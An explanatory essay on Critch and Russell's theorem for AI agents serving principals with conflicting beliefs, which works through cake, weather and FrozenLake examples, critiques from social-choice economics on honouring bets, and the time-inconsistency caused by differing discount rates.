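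Critch points out that the coin has an odd interpretation, in which the robot behaves as if it were unsure which utility function is correct and could find out by watching the world. He calls the coin a fiction, since Alice and Bob may keep their forecasts and values entirely separate, and says that people often regard mixing the two as a category mistake. But he also suggests that someone whose mind worked roughly this way might feel, when their weights shifted, that they were discovering the answer to a moral question.

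### Working with the weights

Suppose the robot starts with equal weights and sees a red cake. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Only the ratio matters, so we can rescale them to 0.9 and 0.1. With these weights, giving Alice the cake scores 27, splitting it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3.

Before the robot looks, Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that her weight will rise to 0.9 and a 10% chance that it will fall to 0.1, so her expected weight is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Bob expects the same for himself. They can't both be right, since the weights always add up to 1, but both are happy to agree to the policy because each expects to do so well under it. Someone who thought the two colours equally likely would expect each of them to end up with 0.5 on average.

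Weaker disagreement may not change the robot's choice. If Alice thinks the cake is 60% likely to be red and 40% likely to be green, and Bob thinks the reverse, a red cake raises Alice's weight only to 0.6. Giving her the whole cake then scores 18 and splitting it scores 20, so the robot splits the cake whatever its colour. Alice's weight has to exceed ⅔ before she gets more than half.

But small disagreements can add up. Suppose there is a new cake every evening, and Alice always thinks it has a 60% chance of being red while Bob thinks 40%, independently of the earlier cakes. Each red cake multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 1.5, and each green cake divides it by 1.5. Once there have been two more red cakes than green ones, the ratio is 2.25 and Alice's weight is 0.69, so the robot gives her the whole cake. When there have been ten more red cakes than green ones, her weight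 is 0.98.

The cake's colour doesn't help the robot predict anything else. But an observation usually also changes what the principals expect to happen next, and the theorem requires the robot to work out those expectations separately for each principal.

Suppose Alice gives rain an 80% chance, Bob gives it 30%, and they agree that dark clouds appear on 80% of wet evenings and 20% of dry ones. Alice puts the probability of clouds at 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and Bob puts it at 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. If the robot starts with equal weights and sees clouds, the new weights are 0.64 for Alice and 0.36 for Bob. The clouds also raise Alice's chance of rain to 94% and Bob's to 63%.

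The robot can now clean the study, which is worth 5 to Alice and nothing to Bob, or clean the workshop, which is worth nothing to Alice and 6 to Bob. It can also walk the dog, which is worth 10 to each of them if the evening stays dry and 0 if it rains.

| Job, after the robot has seen clouds | Alice expects | Bob expects | Score with equal weights | Score with updated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
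| Clean the study | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Clean the workshop | 0 | 6 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Walk the dog | 0.6 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

The robot cleans the study with the updated weights, but would have cleaned the workshop with fixed weights. In both columns, it calculates the walk's value to Alice from her forecast and its value to Bob from his, so it never needs a forecast of its own.

Only the robot's observations can change the weights. If the robot cannot tell whether it is raining, no principal gains weight by predicting rain correctly. But a principal can gain weight by predicting something trivial. Suppose Bob knows the quirks of the robot's camera and assigns 60% probability to each of twenty readings that the robot then observes, while Alice assigns each 50%. His weight relative to hers grows by a factor of 1.2²⁰, or about 38, so the robot gives more priority to his preferences about dinner.

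### How far the weights can move

In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Critch said that such an agent settles a small bet between its principals at every time step. He said the weight of a principal with very inaccurate beliefs keeps going down. Whether the weight approaches zero depends on whether that principal learns from the same observations.

In the evening cakes example, Alice always predicts 60% red and Bob always predicts 40%. If 60% of the cakes are red, then after 50 evenings we expect 30 red and 20 green, which makes the ratio about 58 to 1 in Alice's favour. If the true share is 55%, both are wrong, but Alice is closer and her weight still approaches 1, at half the speed. If the true share is 50%, they are equally wrong, and the weights swing back and forth without settling. Over a few evenings, luck can favour the worse forecaster.

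Economists knew a version of this long before 2017. In the 1950s, Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman conjectured that markets move wealth towards traders with more realistic beliefs. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) showed that when consumption is divided Pareto-optimally among people with different beliefs, each person's beliefs and discount factor determine whether their consumption eventually vanishes.

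QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets*, a lecture with code, gives a simple case of their model. A planner divides one unit of a good between two people each period, and each person's utility is the logarithm of what they get. Each person's share equals their current weight, which is also the probability a Bayesian would assign to their model of the world being true. In 10,000 simulated runs of 100 periods, starting from equal weights, a person with correct beliefs ended up with practically all of the good. When the truth was an equal mixture of the two people's models, the person whose model was closer to the truth ended up with 92% of it on average.

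In the interview, Critch guessed that nobody had proved his theorem earlier because people who studied disagreement had analysed static situations, while people who studied sequential decisions had ignored disagreement. That overlooks Blume and Easley, who had combined the two for markets. Critch's theorem covers an agent whose actions change the world and affect what it observes next, and it allows utilities of any form.

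Principals who learn can keep some of their weight permanently. *The Dynamics of Efficient Asset Trading with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Beker and Espino, 2007) studies investors who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. If the investors agree on how the data arise and none has ruled out the truth, the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the data converges, and so do their shares.

For example, suppose that Alice and Bob don't know what share of the cakes will be red. Alice considers each possible share x likely in proportion to x, and Bob considers it likely in proportion to 1 − x. Alice's probability that the first cake will be red is then ⅔, and Bob's is ⅓. After some number of cakes, starting from equal weights, the ratio of her weight to his is

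(red cakes + 1) / (green cakes + 1)

If 60% of the cakes are red in the long run, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's approaches 1.5, so her weight settles at 0.6 and his at 0.4. By then they make almost the same predictions about the cakes, but their weights still differ because Alice's first predictions were better.

Beker and Espino also show that a planner in their model can remember just the ratio of probabilities, the current state and each person's current beliefs instead of the whole history. The robot could keep the ratio as a single running number.

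### An agent on a frozen lake

Desai and colleagues tested the theorem in a modified version of FrozenLake, a simple game in which an agent moves north, south, east or west across a grid to reach a goal. The ice may be slippery, in which case a move fails with probability 0.2 and takes the agent to the wrong neighbouring square. The researchers put two goals on the grid, one for each of two principals, Alice and Bob. Alice believes the ice isn't slippery, and Bob believes it is.

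The agent always sees where it is but doesn't know whose model of the ice is true, and its belief about this gives the two weights. Its policy comes from point-based value iteration, an approximate method, run in advance, that works out the best action for a sample of possible beliefs (here 331) instead of for every belief.

In the first run the ice was not slippery. The agent set off towards Bob's goal in the top right corner, but at the ninth frame, after eight moves without a slip, it turned downward towards Alice's goal. Alice had given each move without a slip a probability of 1 and Bob had given it 0.8, so each one multiplied the ratio of her weight to his by 1.25. Eight such moves multiplied the ratio by about 6, which would raise Alice's weight from 0.2, for instance, to 0.6.

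In the second run the ice was slippery, and the agent slipped on its first move. Alice had considered this impossible, so her weight fell to zero and could not recover, and the agent went to Bob's goal. Had Alice allowed a 1% chance of slipping, the slip would have divided the ratio of her weight to Bob's by 20, and she could have regained some of her weight later.

A principal who expects little more from the agent may want to stop cooperating, so the researchers also estimated how much reward the losing principal would expect along the route. From each position, they simulated the rest of the journey 100 times in the world as the loser believed it to be, and averaged the reward.

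In the first run, Bob's expected reward stayed high until the ninth frame because he kept expecting a slip, which would have settled the bet in his favour. It then fell sharply. By his beliefs, the chance of eight clean moves in a row was only 0.8⁸, or about 17%. In the second run, Alice could tell after one move that the agent would never reach her goal.

These runs show that a standard algorithm can produce the behaviour the theorem describes. They are only a demonstration, because the world was tiny, one principal was exactly right each time, and both principals were simulated.

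### What the theorem assumes

The principals choose the policy before the agent starts, both know what it is, and neither can change it later. Critch and Russell acknowledge that real principals usually remain part of the agent's environment and may keep some control over it, but they leave this to future work. Whether a principal who has lost the bet will keep supporting the agent is a separate problem.

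The agent has full memory, so its choices can depend on everything it has observed and done. Without full memory, a robot that saw the cake at noon might forget its colour by dinner and be unable to settle the bet.

The robot can also randomize at the outset, which makes the set of achievable expected payoffs in the proof convex. If it could not randomize, the earlier compromise worth only 4 to each owner would be Pareto-optimal, yet no weights on the owners' payoffs would select it.

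A more demanding assumption is that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice found out that Bob had seen the cake in the shop, she would presumably abandon her 90% estimate and adopt his view. With equal weights and the same beliefs, the robot would split the cake, and each of them would expect 20 instead of 27, because the extra 7 came entirely from their disagreement.

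Critch himself doubts that people often reach a settled disagreement. In the interview, he argued that people who think they have reached one usually find, if they keep talking, that they misunderstood each other or had different information. He made this point about Aumann's theorem, but it applies equally to his own. His first paper suggests that Alice might give up some of her weight in exchange for what Bob knows, but leaves open how to arrange such a trade.

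The robot also needs the principals' true beliefs, and they may have a reason to misreport them. In the cake example, suppose Alice claims to think that red and green are equally likely, while Bob honestly reports his 90% for green. With equal starting weights, a red cake raises Alice's weight to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 0.83, so she still gets all of it. A green cake lowers her weight only to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or 0.36, which is above ⅓, so the robot splits it. Alice now expects 29 instead of 27 by her real beliefs, and Bob expects 18 by his. Critch lists honest reporting as an open problem and suggests starting from the economic literature on designing rules that reward it.

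The theorem determines how the weights change but not their starting values. A robot that ignores Bob completely is Pareto-optimal in the sense used in Critch's first paper. The principals have to bargain over the starting weights, and each will compare the result with what they could get without an agreement.

Even the right weights may not secure a particular bargain. Suppose Alice could get 28 on her own and Bob could get 20. Giving Alice a weight of 9/11 makes the second and third plans in the first table tie, at (29, 18) and (27, 27). Neither plan satisfies both principals, but a fair coin toss between the plans does, because it gives Alice 28 and Bob 22.5. The weights alone don't make the robot toss the coin. Critch suggests changing the utilities very slightly to curve the edge of the shape, which would give each point on it its own weights.

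## Whether an agent should honour agreements that rest on conflicting beliefs

A designer can build a robot that settles its owners' bets. The cake example gives a reason to build one, because Alice and Bob each expected 27 from betting on the cake's colour and only 20 from splitting the cake. This does not by itself show that the designer should build it.

The simplest argument for honouring such an agreement is that both owners want it. They know the terms, and nobody else has a stake in the cake. If the robot refuses to bet, they may also refuse to share a robot. Suppose that without one they would race to the kitchen, and each is 80% sure of winning the whole cake, which is worth 30. Each expects 24 from the race, so neither will accept a robot that always splits the cake, but both will accept one that bets. The companies and states that Critch and Russell have in mind can also walk away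 from a joint venture or a treaty, and the alternative is perhaps worse than a race.

The argument against honouring the bet is that Alice and Bob can't both be right. If the chance of a red cake is p, the bet is worth 30p to Alice and 30(1 − p) to Bob. The total is 30 whatever p is, while splitting the cake gives a total of 40. By Alice's forecast, the bet raises her expectation by 7 and lowers Bob's by 17, from 20 to 3. Bob's forecast gives the same figures with the names reversed. So no single forecast the robot could use makes the bet better than splitting for both of them.

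### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Gilboa and colleagues describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn. For each man, winning is worth 1, calling off the duel 0 and losing, which is fatal, −5. Fighting is worthwhile only for a man who puts his chance of winning above 5/6, or about 83%. Each puts his own at 85% or more, so both prefer to fight. If they shared a forecast, their chances of winning would add up to 100%, and at least one would prefer to call off the duel. Gilboa and colleagues argue only that society can't use the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel shouldn't take place.

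Mongin calls agreement on an option for incompatible reasons "spurious unanimity". In his example, an international organization offers to build a bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-growing neighbour. Some of the poor country's people welcome the bridge because they expect it to sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The rest welcome it because they expect it to bring a little convenience and leave that way of life intact. Mongin thinks this unanimity gives the organization no case for paying for the bridge.

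He argues that an impartial observer needs reasons for ranking one option above another, and that other people's preferences are not reasons in themselves. The observer must therefore rely on the reasons behind the preferences. When these conflict, the observer must decide which side is right, and the Pareto principle doesn't help with that. The bridge may still be a good idea, but the observer can conclude this only by siding with one of the groups.

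Mongin applies the argument even when nobody is uncertain. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make the poor better off. One group likes only the first effect and the other likes only the second, but each supports the bridge because it thinks the effect it likes outweighs the one it dislikes. Mongin says the observer shouldn't simply endorse this agreement either. That seems too strict for a household robot, because many ordinary compromises look like this. Alice may put up with Bob's music for the sake of dinner while Bob puts up with dinner for the sake of the music, and neither is mistaken about anything.

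In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2013), Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler object only to agreements that depend on conflicting beliefs. They compare two trades. In the first, two people each have an apple and a banana, and they swap because one prefers apples and the other prefers bananas. In the second, two people with a dollar each bet on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. The same equations describe both trades, and both parties are happy with each. The difference is that the swap depends on tastes, which can't be wrong, while the bet depends on two forecasts that can't both be right.

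### Respecting unanimity only where beliefs agree

One remedy, from Gilboa and colleagues, is to apply Pareto indifference only to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. This includes "cook if a fair coin lands heads, otherwise clean" but excludes the cake bet, because Alice thinks she has a 90% chance of getting the cake and Bob thinks she has a 10% chance.

They proved that the aggregate meets this condition if and only if its utility is a weighted sum of the principals' utilities and its belief is a weighted sum of their beliefs, with the belief weights adding up to 1. They assume that everyone, including the aggregate, maximizes expected utility and that events can be divided ever more finely. The part about utilities is Harsanyi's theorem, because the condition covers only lotteries whose odds the principals agree on.

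The part about beliefs is more surprising, since the condition covers only events whose probabilities the principals agree on. Suppose Alice and Bob both give some event a probability of ½. Each is indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. The robot must be indifferent too, so it must also give the event a probability of ½. The rest of the proof extends this to events they disagree about, and shows that the robot's probability for any event must be a linear function of the principals' probabilities for it.

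The weights in this theorem can be negative. If Alice puts the chance of rain at 80% and Bob puts it at 30%, a forecast of 95% is allowed, because it is 1.3 times hers minus 0.3 times his. To keep the robot's forecast between theirs, the designer can add a condition that Mongin discusses, which requires that if all the principals think one event more likely than another, its aggregate probability must also be higher.

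With equal weights, the robot puts the chance of a red cake at 50% and adds up the owners' utilities. It then splits the cake whatever its colour.

This robot's forecast still moves towards that of the owner who predicted better. When the robot updates by Bayes' rule, the weights on the two forecasts change in the same way as the weights on the owners' utilities in Critch and Russell's theorem.

In the earlier example with dark clouds, the observation raises Alice's weight from 0.5 to 0.64. Critch and Russell's robot applies this weight to her wishes and cleans her study. The averaging robot applies it to her forecast and puts the chance of rain at 83%, but still weights the owners' wishes equally. It scores the workshop at 3, the study at 2.5 and the dog walk at 1.7, so it cleans Bob's workshop.

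I find this division of influence attractive, since an owner should not get a cleaner study for forecasting clouds well. It also restores the single reward if the owners have the same discount factor, because the robot has one belief and fixed weights, so the designer can use an ordinary weighted sum of the owners' rewards. The drawback is that the robot will sometimes overrule both owners, as in Raiffa's example, where it chose x although both preferred y.

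Even agreement about probabilities can be misleading, as it was when two different weather reports each raised a forecast to 80%. Mongin gives a more extreme case, with an urn in which, say, 10% of the balls are white and the rest are black. Alice and Bob each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Each then estimates the probability that they drew an even number of white balls between them, meaning none or two.

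Someone who has drawn a white ball thinks the other person probably drew a black one, and so answers 10%. If Alice and Bob both answer 10%, both must have drawn white balls, so the number is certainly even. If they hear each other's answers, each can work this out, and both change their answers to 100%.

*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises this problem as an objection to the restricted Pareto condition. Mongin and Pivato call the problem "complementary ignorance". Alice and Bob agree on the odds, so the condition requires the robot to accept their 10%, even though the two answers together prove it wrong. The condition is therefore much safer if the principals first share what they know.

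### Could any single belief support the deal?

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler propose a test that doesn't require the aggregate to have a belief. One option no-betting-Pareto dominates another if everyone affected by the switch strictly prefers it given their own beliefs, and if there is some single belief, which nobody has to hold, under which they would all still prefer it.

The test permits many deals between people who disagree. Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million or lose the $1 million invested in it. She puts the chance of success at 90% but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry puts it at 30% and offers to provide the $1 million in return for half the profit. He gains on average if the chance is above 1/6, and Agnes gains at any chance above zero because she risks nothing. If both believed 30%, they would still want the deal, so the deal passes the test.

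The cake bet fails because no single probability makes both Alice and Bob better off than with half a cake. Alice does better only if 30p is more than 20, so p must be above ⅔, while Bob does better only if p is below ⅓. Raiffa's example fails for the same reason, since Alice prefers y only if the chance of rain is above 75% and Bob prefers it only if the chance is below 50%.

A theorem in the same paper can be used to check the second condition without searching through beliefs. A suitable belief exists if and only if, for every way of weighting the people affected, the new option has the higher weighted total in at least one state. With equal weights, the cake bet totals 15 whether the cake is red or green, and splitting totals 20, so no belief supports the bet. The check uses only the principals' utilities, so they can't influence it by lying about their forecasts.

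The test still doesn't determine what the robot should do. Splitting the cake doesn't no-betting-Pareto dominate the bet, because neither owner prefers splitting. The test only removes the owners' unanimity as an argument for the bet, so the designer needs a separate argument for splitting.

The criterion can also approve a deal because of a belief that seems absurd to everyone involved. In another of the paper's examples, Abigail and Bart have 2 each and can put it into a venture. Abigail ends up with 3 and Bart with 0 in the first state, Abigail with 0 and Bart with 3 in the second, and each with 4 in the third. Abigail is certain of the first state and Bart of the second. The deal passes because both would gain if the three states were equally likely, though both think the third is impossible. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler reply that since Abigail and Bart can't both be right, both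 may be wrong. They admit, however, that a modeller could make a bet pass by adding a state in which the deal makes everyone extremely well off.

### Condemning the bet without knowing who is right

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, go further and give grounds for rejecting some bets outright. In their example, the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson bet on whether a pillow had a natural filling. Joe was 90% sure that it did, and Bob was 90% sure that it didn't. They had to cut the pillow open to find out. The loser would pay the winner $100, and the winner would spend $50 on replacing the pillow. Each expected to make $35, but together they would lose $50 whoever was right.

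Brunnermeier and colleagues count any weighted average of the people's beliefs as a reasonable belief. An outcome is belief-neutral inefficient if, under every reasonable belief, some alternative would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The alternative can differ between beliefs, but each comparison uses the same belief for everyone.

In the cake example, if the chance of red is 50%, the bet is worth 15 to each owner, and splitting is worth 20 to each. If the chance is 90%, the bet is worth 27 to Alice and 3 to Bob. The robot could instead give Alice the whole cake with probability 0.8 and otherwise split it, which is worth 28 to her and 4 to him. For every forecast between 10% and 90%, there is an alternative that is better for both owners, so the bet is belief-neutral inefficient. Always splitting the cake is efficient under all of these forecasts.

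The criterion is inconclusive when the size of the total depends on whose beliefs are right. If Bob had thought the pillow was poisonous, cutting it open might have raised the total under his beliefs but lowered it under Joe's. In such cases, Brunnermeier and colleagues advise the planner not to intervene.

They reach a firmer verdict than the no-betting test does because they ignore what people expect under their own beliefs. They justify this by assuming that the planner knows some beliefs are distorted, for example because psychologists have evidence of overconfidence. A designer who doesn't know whether Alice's or Bob's beliefs are distorted can't draw the same conclusion.

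### More ways for unanimity to mislead

Even people with identical beliefs can agree spuriously if those beliefs are imprecise. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* gives an example with two politicians, Ann and Bob, who both think an event has a probability between 20% and 80%. A reform is worth 30 to Ann if the event happens and −70 if it doesn't. For Bob, these values are swapped. The status quo is worth 0 to both.

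Ann can't be sure that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because the reform is worth 10 to her on average if the probability is 80%. Bob can't be sure either, because it is worth 10 to him on average if the probability is 20%. If the aggregate must share any such unanimous doubt, it can't add their utilities, because the sum for the reform is −40 whatever happens and the status quo always has the higher total. The paper proves that when everyone's beliefs are imprecise and their tastes are sufficiently different, an aggregate that respects these doubts must adopt one person's tastes and ignore everyone else's.

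The impossibility disappears if the aggregate has to respect unanimous doubts only when tastes don't conflict. It must then keep a range of beliefs. For any choice of one belief from each person's range, the aggregate's range must include some weighted average of them. If Ann's range is 60–80% and Bob's is 20–30%, the aggregate's range can't be 80% alone, because for the pair (60%, 30%) it must include a value between 30% and 60%. A robot with a range of beliefs may be unable to rank some options, so it needs a rule for choosing among them.

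Giving principals or the aggregate more flexible preferences than expected utility doesn't remove the problem in general. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves that the ordinary Pareto principle also leads to an impossibility for a much broader class of preferences, and gives a sufficient condition for that impossibility.

Unanimity can also be unconvincing when the dispute is only about facts. In an example from *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024), several experts agree that a risky option is worth 100 but hold very different beliefs. The decision maker may take this disagreement as a sign that the panel is unreliable and choose a safe option. She has less reason to do so if she is confident in the experts.

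Averaging beliefs also gives principals a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the robot can walk the dog, which is worth 10 to each owner if it stays dry and nothing if it rains, or clean the study, which is now worth 8 to Alice and nothing to Bob. If Alice honestly forecasts an 80% chance of rain and Bob 30%, the robot uses the average, 55%. The walk is then worth an average of 4.5 per owner and the study 4, so the robot walks the dog. By her own forecast, Alice expects only 2 from the walk, compared with 8 from a clean study. If she claims to be certain of rain, the average forecast rises to 65%, the walk's average value falls to 3.5, and the robot cleans her study.

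Rules that leave no room for such lies are very restrictive. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) reports a 2020 result by Bahel and Sprumont about rules that choose a plan from people's stated beliefs and tastes. If no one can ever gain by lying and the rule respects unanimity, then some person must be the dictator in each state. Such a rule would never split a cake between two people who each want all of it.

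### When the robot knows more than its owners

Pitis objects that the policy in Desai and colleagues' paper is socially suboptimal when the agent has better information than its principals. Suppose, in the example with the clouds, that the robot has an excellent weather model that its owners don't know about, and the model gives a 95% chance of a dry evening. The walk is then worth 9.5 to each owner, which is better for both than any cleaning job. But Critch and Russell's policy uses the owners' forecasts, which make the walk worth only 0.6 to Alice and 3.7 to Bob. The robot therefore cleans the study, which is worth 5 to Alice and nothing to Bob.

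Pitis concludes that designers should try to unify the probabilities. The objection is weaker if the owners know about the weather model and trust it. Both owners then treat the robot's forecast as evidence and revise their own, and the robot walks the dog. The loss remains if the owners have never heard of the model or don't believe it. Using the robot's forecast anyway would help them if the model is as good as the designer thinks, but they would have to accept decisions that look wrong to both of them.

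Sharing information before choosing a policy would also remove many bets. Brunnermeier and colleagues list three sources of disagreement: different information, mistakes in updating and different priors. By Aumann's theorem, different information alone can't sustain a disagreement that everyone knows about. By the related no-trade theorem, rational people with a common prior won't bet merely because they have different information, since each would treat the other's willingness to bet as evidence. So if Alice and Bob have shared their information and both still want to bet, either they started with different priors or at least one of them is reasoning badly.

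If one owner is reasoning badly, the case for the bet is weak, because the robot would be exploiting that owner's mistake for the other's benefit. The question is harder when the owners have different priors, because neither has made an error that the other could point out, and both accept the risk of losing. But under any shared forecast, the bet still gives a lower total than splitting.

Brunnermeier and colleagues set different priors aside and concentrate on mistakes, whereas Critch and Russell assume a settled disagreement. The two papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Critch and Russell recommend further work on helping principals reach a settled disagreement, and a robot could help by telling each owner what the other has seen before asking them to agree on a policy.

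### Letting the market decide

Financial markets settle bets between people with conflicting beliefs every day, and the worse forecasters can lose their wealth. The economist Alvaro Sandroni gave conditions for this in 2000, and Blume and Easley extended the analysis in the paper discussed earlier. The conditions are that traders can bet on every event, that they discount the future equally, and that the total amount available to consume neither shrinks to nothing nor grows without limit. Under these conditions, if one trader's forecasts are persistently worse than another's, the worse forecaster's share of consumption approaches zero, whatever the two traders' attitudes to risk.

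The result can fail if traders can't bet on every event. A trader who is too optimistic about an investment may save more than the others and grow rich despite the mistake.

A robot that follows Critch and Russell's theorem works like a market in which its owners can bet on everything it observes. But a trader decides how much to stake and can stop after a loss, while Bob stakes his priority in everything the robot does and, by assumption, can't withdraw. Accurate traders also make prices more informative for everybody else, whereas ignoring Bob's wishes because he misjudged the cakes does nobody else any good. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler find the case for restricting bets most compelling for institutions that manage other people's money, such as retirement funds, and the designer of a shared robot is in a similar position.

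The condition about discounting matters even when every other condition holds. Suppose that 60% of the evening cakes are red, as Alice predicts, while Bob always predicts 40%. Her better forecasts multiply the ratio of her weight to his by about 1.084 per evening in the long run. Now suppose her discount factor is 0.9 and his is 0.99. A policy that is Pareto-optimal from the first evening also multiplies the ratio by 0.9/0.99, or about 0.909, for each evening of delay. The combined factor is about 0.986, so Alice's share approaches zero even though her forecasts are correct.

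## Different discount rates make a group's choices inconsistent over time

In the last example, different discount factors moved priority away from Alice even though she had judged the cakes correctly. They also make a group's choices inconsistent over time, even when the principals agree on every fact and enjoy the same things.

Suppose the robot arranges treats that Alice and Bob share, and each treat is worth the same to both. Alice's discount factor is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.5. The robot gives them equal weights, so it discounts a treat t steps away by the average of 0.9ᵗ and 0.5ᵗ.

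| Steps of delay | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.656 |
| Bob | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Group (average) | 1 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.427 | 0.359 |
| Group's factor for the latest step | | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The numbers in the last row rise towards 0.9, whereas they would all be the same if the group discounted exponentially, as Alice and Bob each do. The group's discount factor for one more step is an average of Alice's 0.9 and Bob's 0.5, weighted by how much a treat at that distance still counts for each person. Tonight the weights are equal, but three steps ahead they are 0.729 and 0.125, which puts 85% of the weight on Alice's factor.

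### A plan that the robot abandons

The household can have a treat worth 10 tonight or one worth 13 at the next step. The robot scores the later treat at 13 × 0.70 = 9.1, so it chooses the 10. Now suppose it must plan ahead, choosing between 10 at step 3 and 13 at step 4. It scores them at 10 × 0.427 = 4.27 and 13 × 0.359 = 4.67, so it plans to wait for the 13. But when step 3 arrives, the 10 is available at once and the 13 is one step away. If the robot still uses equal weights, it scores them at 10 and 9.1 and takes the 10.

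Neither owner has changed their mind. Alice would always wait one step for the 13 because it is worth 11.7 to her, and Bob never would because it is worth only 6.5 to him.

The reversal can leave both Alice and Bob worse off. Suppose the robot can book the 13 in advance for a fee of 0.3, which it pays tonight. Booking raises its score from 4.27 to 4.37 after the fee, so it books. At step 3 it can cancel for a fee of 0.8 and take the 10, which leaves 9.2. Keeping the booking would score 9.1, so it cancels. Alice and Bob end up with the 10 after two fees, when they could have had it without paying either. A robot that foresaw the cancellation wouldn't book, but it would then end up with the 10, which it ranks lower tonight.

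Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, call this pattern present bias. They proved that, if everyone values a given period's consumption alike, a weighted sum is always present-biased when at least two people with different discount factors have positive weights. *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (2016) shows that, under standard axioms, their definition is equivalent to strictly decreasing impatience, meaning that the group becomes steadily more patient as both options move further into the future.

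Some mixtures of discount factors reproduce formulas that economists use for impulsive individuals. If the group's factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of δᵗ is 1/(1 + t), so the group discounts hyperbolically, by 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. If Bob cares only about tonight and Alice's factor is 0.9, the group discounts by 1, 0.45, 0.405 and so on. It halves the value of anything that isn't immediate and is otherwise as patient as Alice. Jackson and Yariv suggest that a single person who behaves like this may be balancing several motives that differ in patience.

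In *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (2026), a planner sets a firm's dividends for shareholders with different discount rates, and the plans become time-inconsistent even if the planner simply averages across them.

### Discounting the distant future

The economists Stephen Marglin (1963) and Martin Feldstein (1964) noticed that it is hard to find one constant discount rate for a society whose members discount differently. In *Gamma Discounting* (2001), Weitzman surveyed 2,160 economists and found that even if each of them believes in a constant rate, the wide spread of their opinions makes the effective social rate decline significantly over time.

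Suppose one economist recommends discounting at 1% a year and another at 7%, both compounded continuously. The planner averages their discount factors, then finds the constant rate that would give the same average.

| Delay | 1 year | 50 years | 100 years | 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent constant rate | 4.0% | 2.3% | 1.7% | 1.3% |

With this method, a benefit of $1 million in 200 years is worth about $67,700 today. At a constant 4%, the average of the two rates, it is worth $335. After 200 years, the 7% economist's discount factor is practically zero, so nearly all of the value comes from the economist who recommended 1%.

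The UK and France had already adopted declining discount rates when Cropper, Freeman and colleagues (2014) asked, in *Declining Discount Rates*, whether the United States should do the same. Weitzman averaged opinions about the right rate, whereas Alice and Bob differ in how patient they are, but the arithmetic is the same.

### Jackson and Yariv's theorem

*Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2015), the published version of the paper, shows that if there is any difference in discounting, every Pareto-efficient and non-dictatorial way of aggregating the utility functions is time-inconsistent. Replacing the weighted sum with a formula that maximizes the lower of the two totals or penalizes inequality therefore wouldn't avoid the reversal.

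In this setting, a group chooses a stream of consumption, one amount per period, shared by all its members, such as the yearly budget of a public park. Person i values the stream c₁, c₂, … at the sum over t of δᵢᵗuᵢ(cₜ), where the discount factor δᵢ is between 0 and 1 and the utility uᵢ rises with consumption. The group's aggregate objective may be any sufficiently smooth function of the stream that respects unanimous preferences.

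The definition of time consistency has two parts. The ranking of two streams must not change when the same period is added to the start of both, and it must not depend on periods in which the streams are identical. The economist Tjalling Koopmans showed in 1960 that a continuous objective with these properties must be a discounted sum, with one discount factor δ and one utility function u. The rest of the proof shows that both δ and u must belong to a member of the group.

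Suppose the robot tries a discount factor of 0.7, halfway between Alice's and Bob's. Treats are currently worth 20 at every step, and someone proposes a change that adds 4.8 tonight, subtracts 14 at the next step and adds 10 at the step after that.

| | Tonight | Next step | Step after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice (0.9) | +4.8 | −12.6 | +8.1 | +0.3 |
| Bob (0.5) | +4.8 | −7.0 | +2.5 | +0.3 |
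| Robot (0.7) | +4.8 | −9.8 | +4.9 | −0.1 |

Alice accepts the change because she hardly discounts the last gain, and Bob accepts it because he heavily discounts the loss. The robot violates unanimity by rejecting it.

The same construction works for any group. Add a small amount ε now, subtract 2ε/δ at the next step and add ε/δ² at the one after. The robot, which discounts by δ, gets ε − 2ε + ε = 0. A person with factor δᵢ gets

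ε(1 − δᵢ/δ)²

which is positive unless δᵢ equals δ. Making the first gain slightly smaller turns the robot's total negative but leaves everyone else's positive. So the robot's discount factor must be exactly the same as somebody's.

Now suppose the robot uses Alice's discount factor, 0.9, but not her tastes. The three-step change then makes almost no difference to Alice or the robot, and it benefits everyone else. Jackson and Yariv combine this change with a much smaller trade between two later periods, which Alice's tastes favour and the robot's do not. Everyone, including Alice, gains from the combination, but the robot's total falls. The robot must therefore share Alice's tastes as well as her discount factor.

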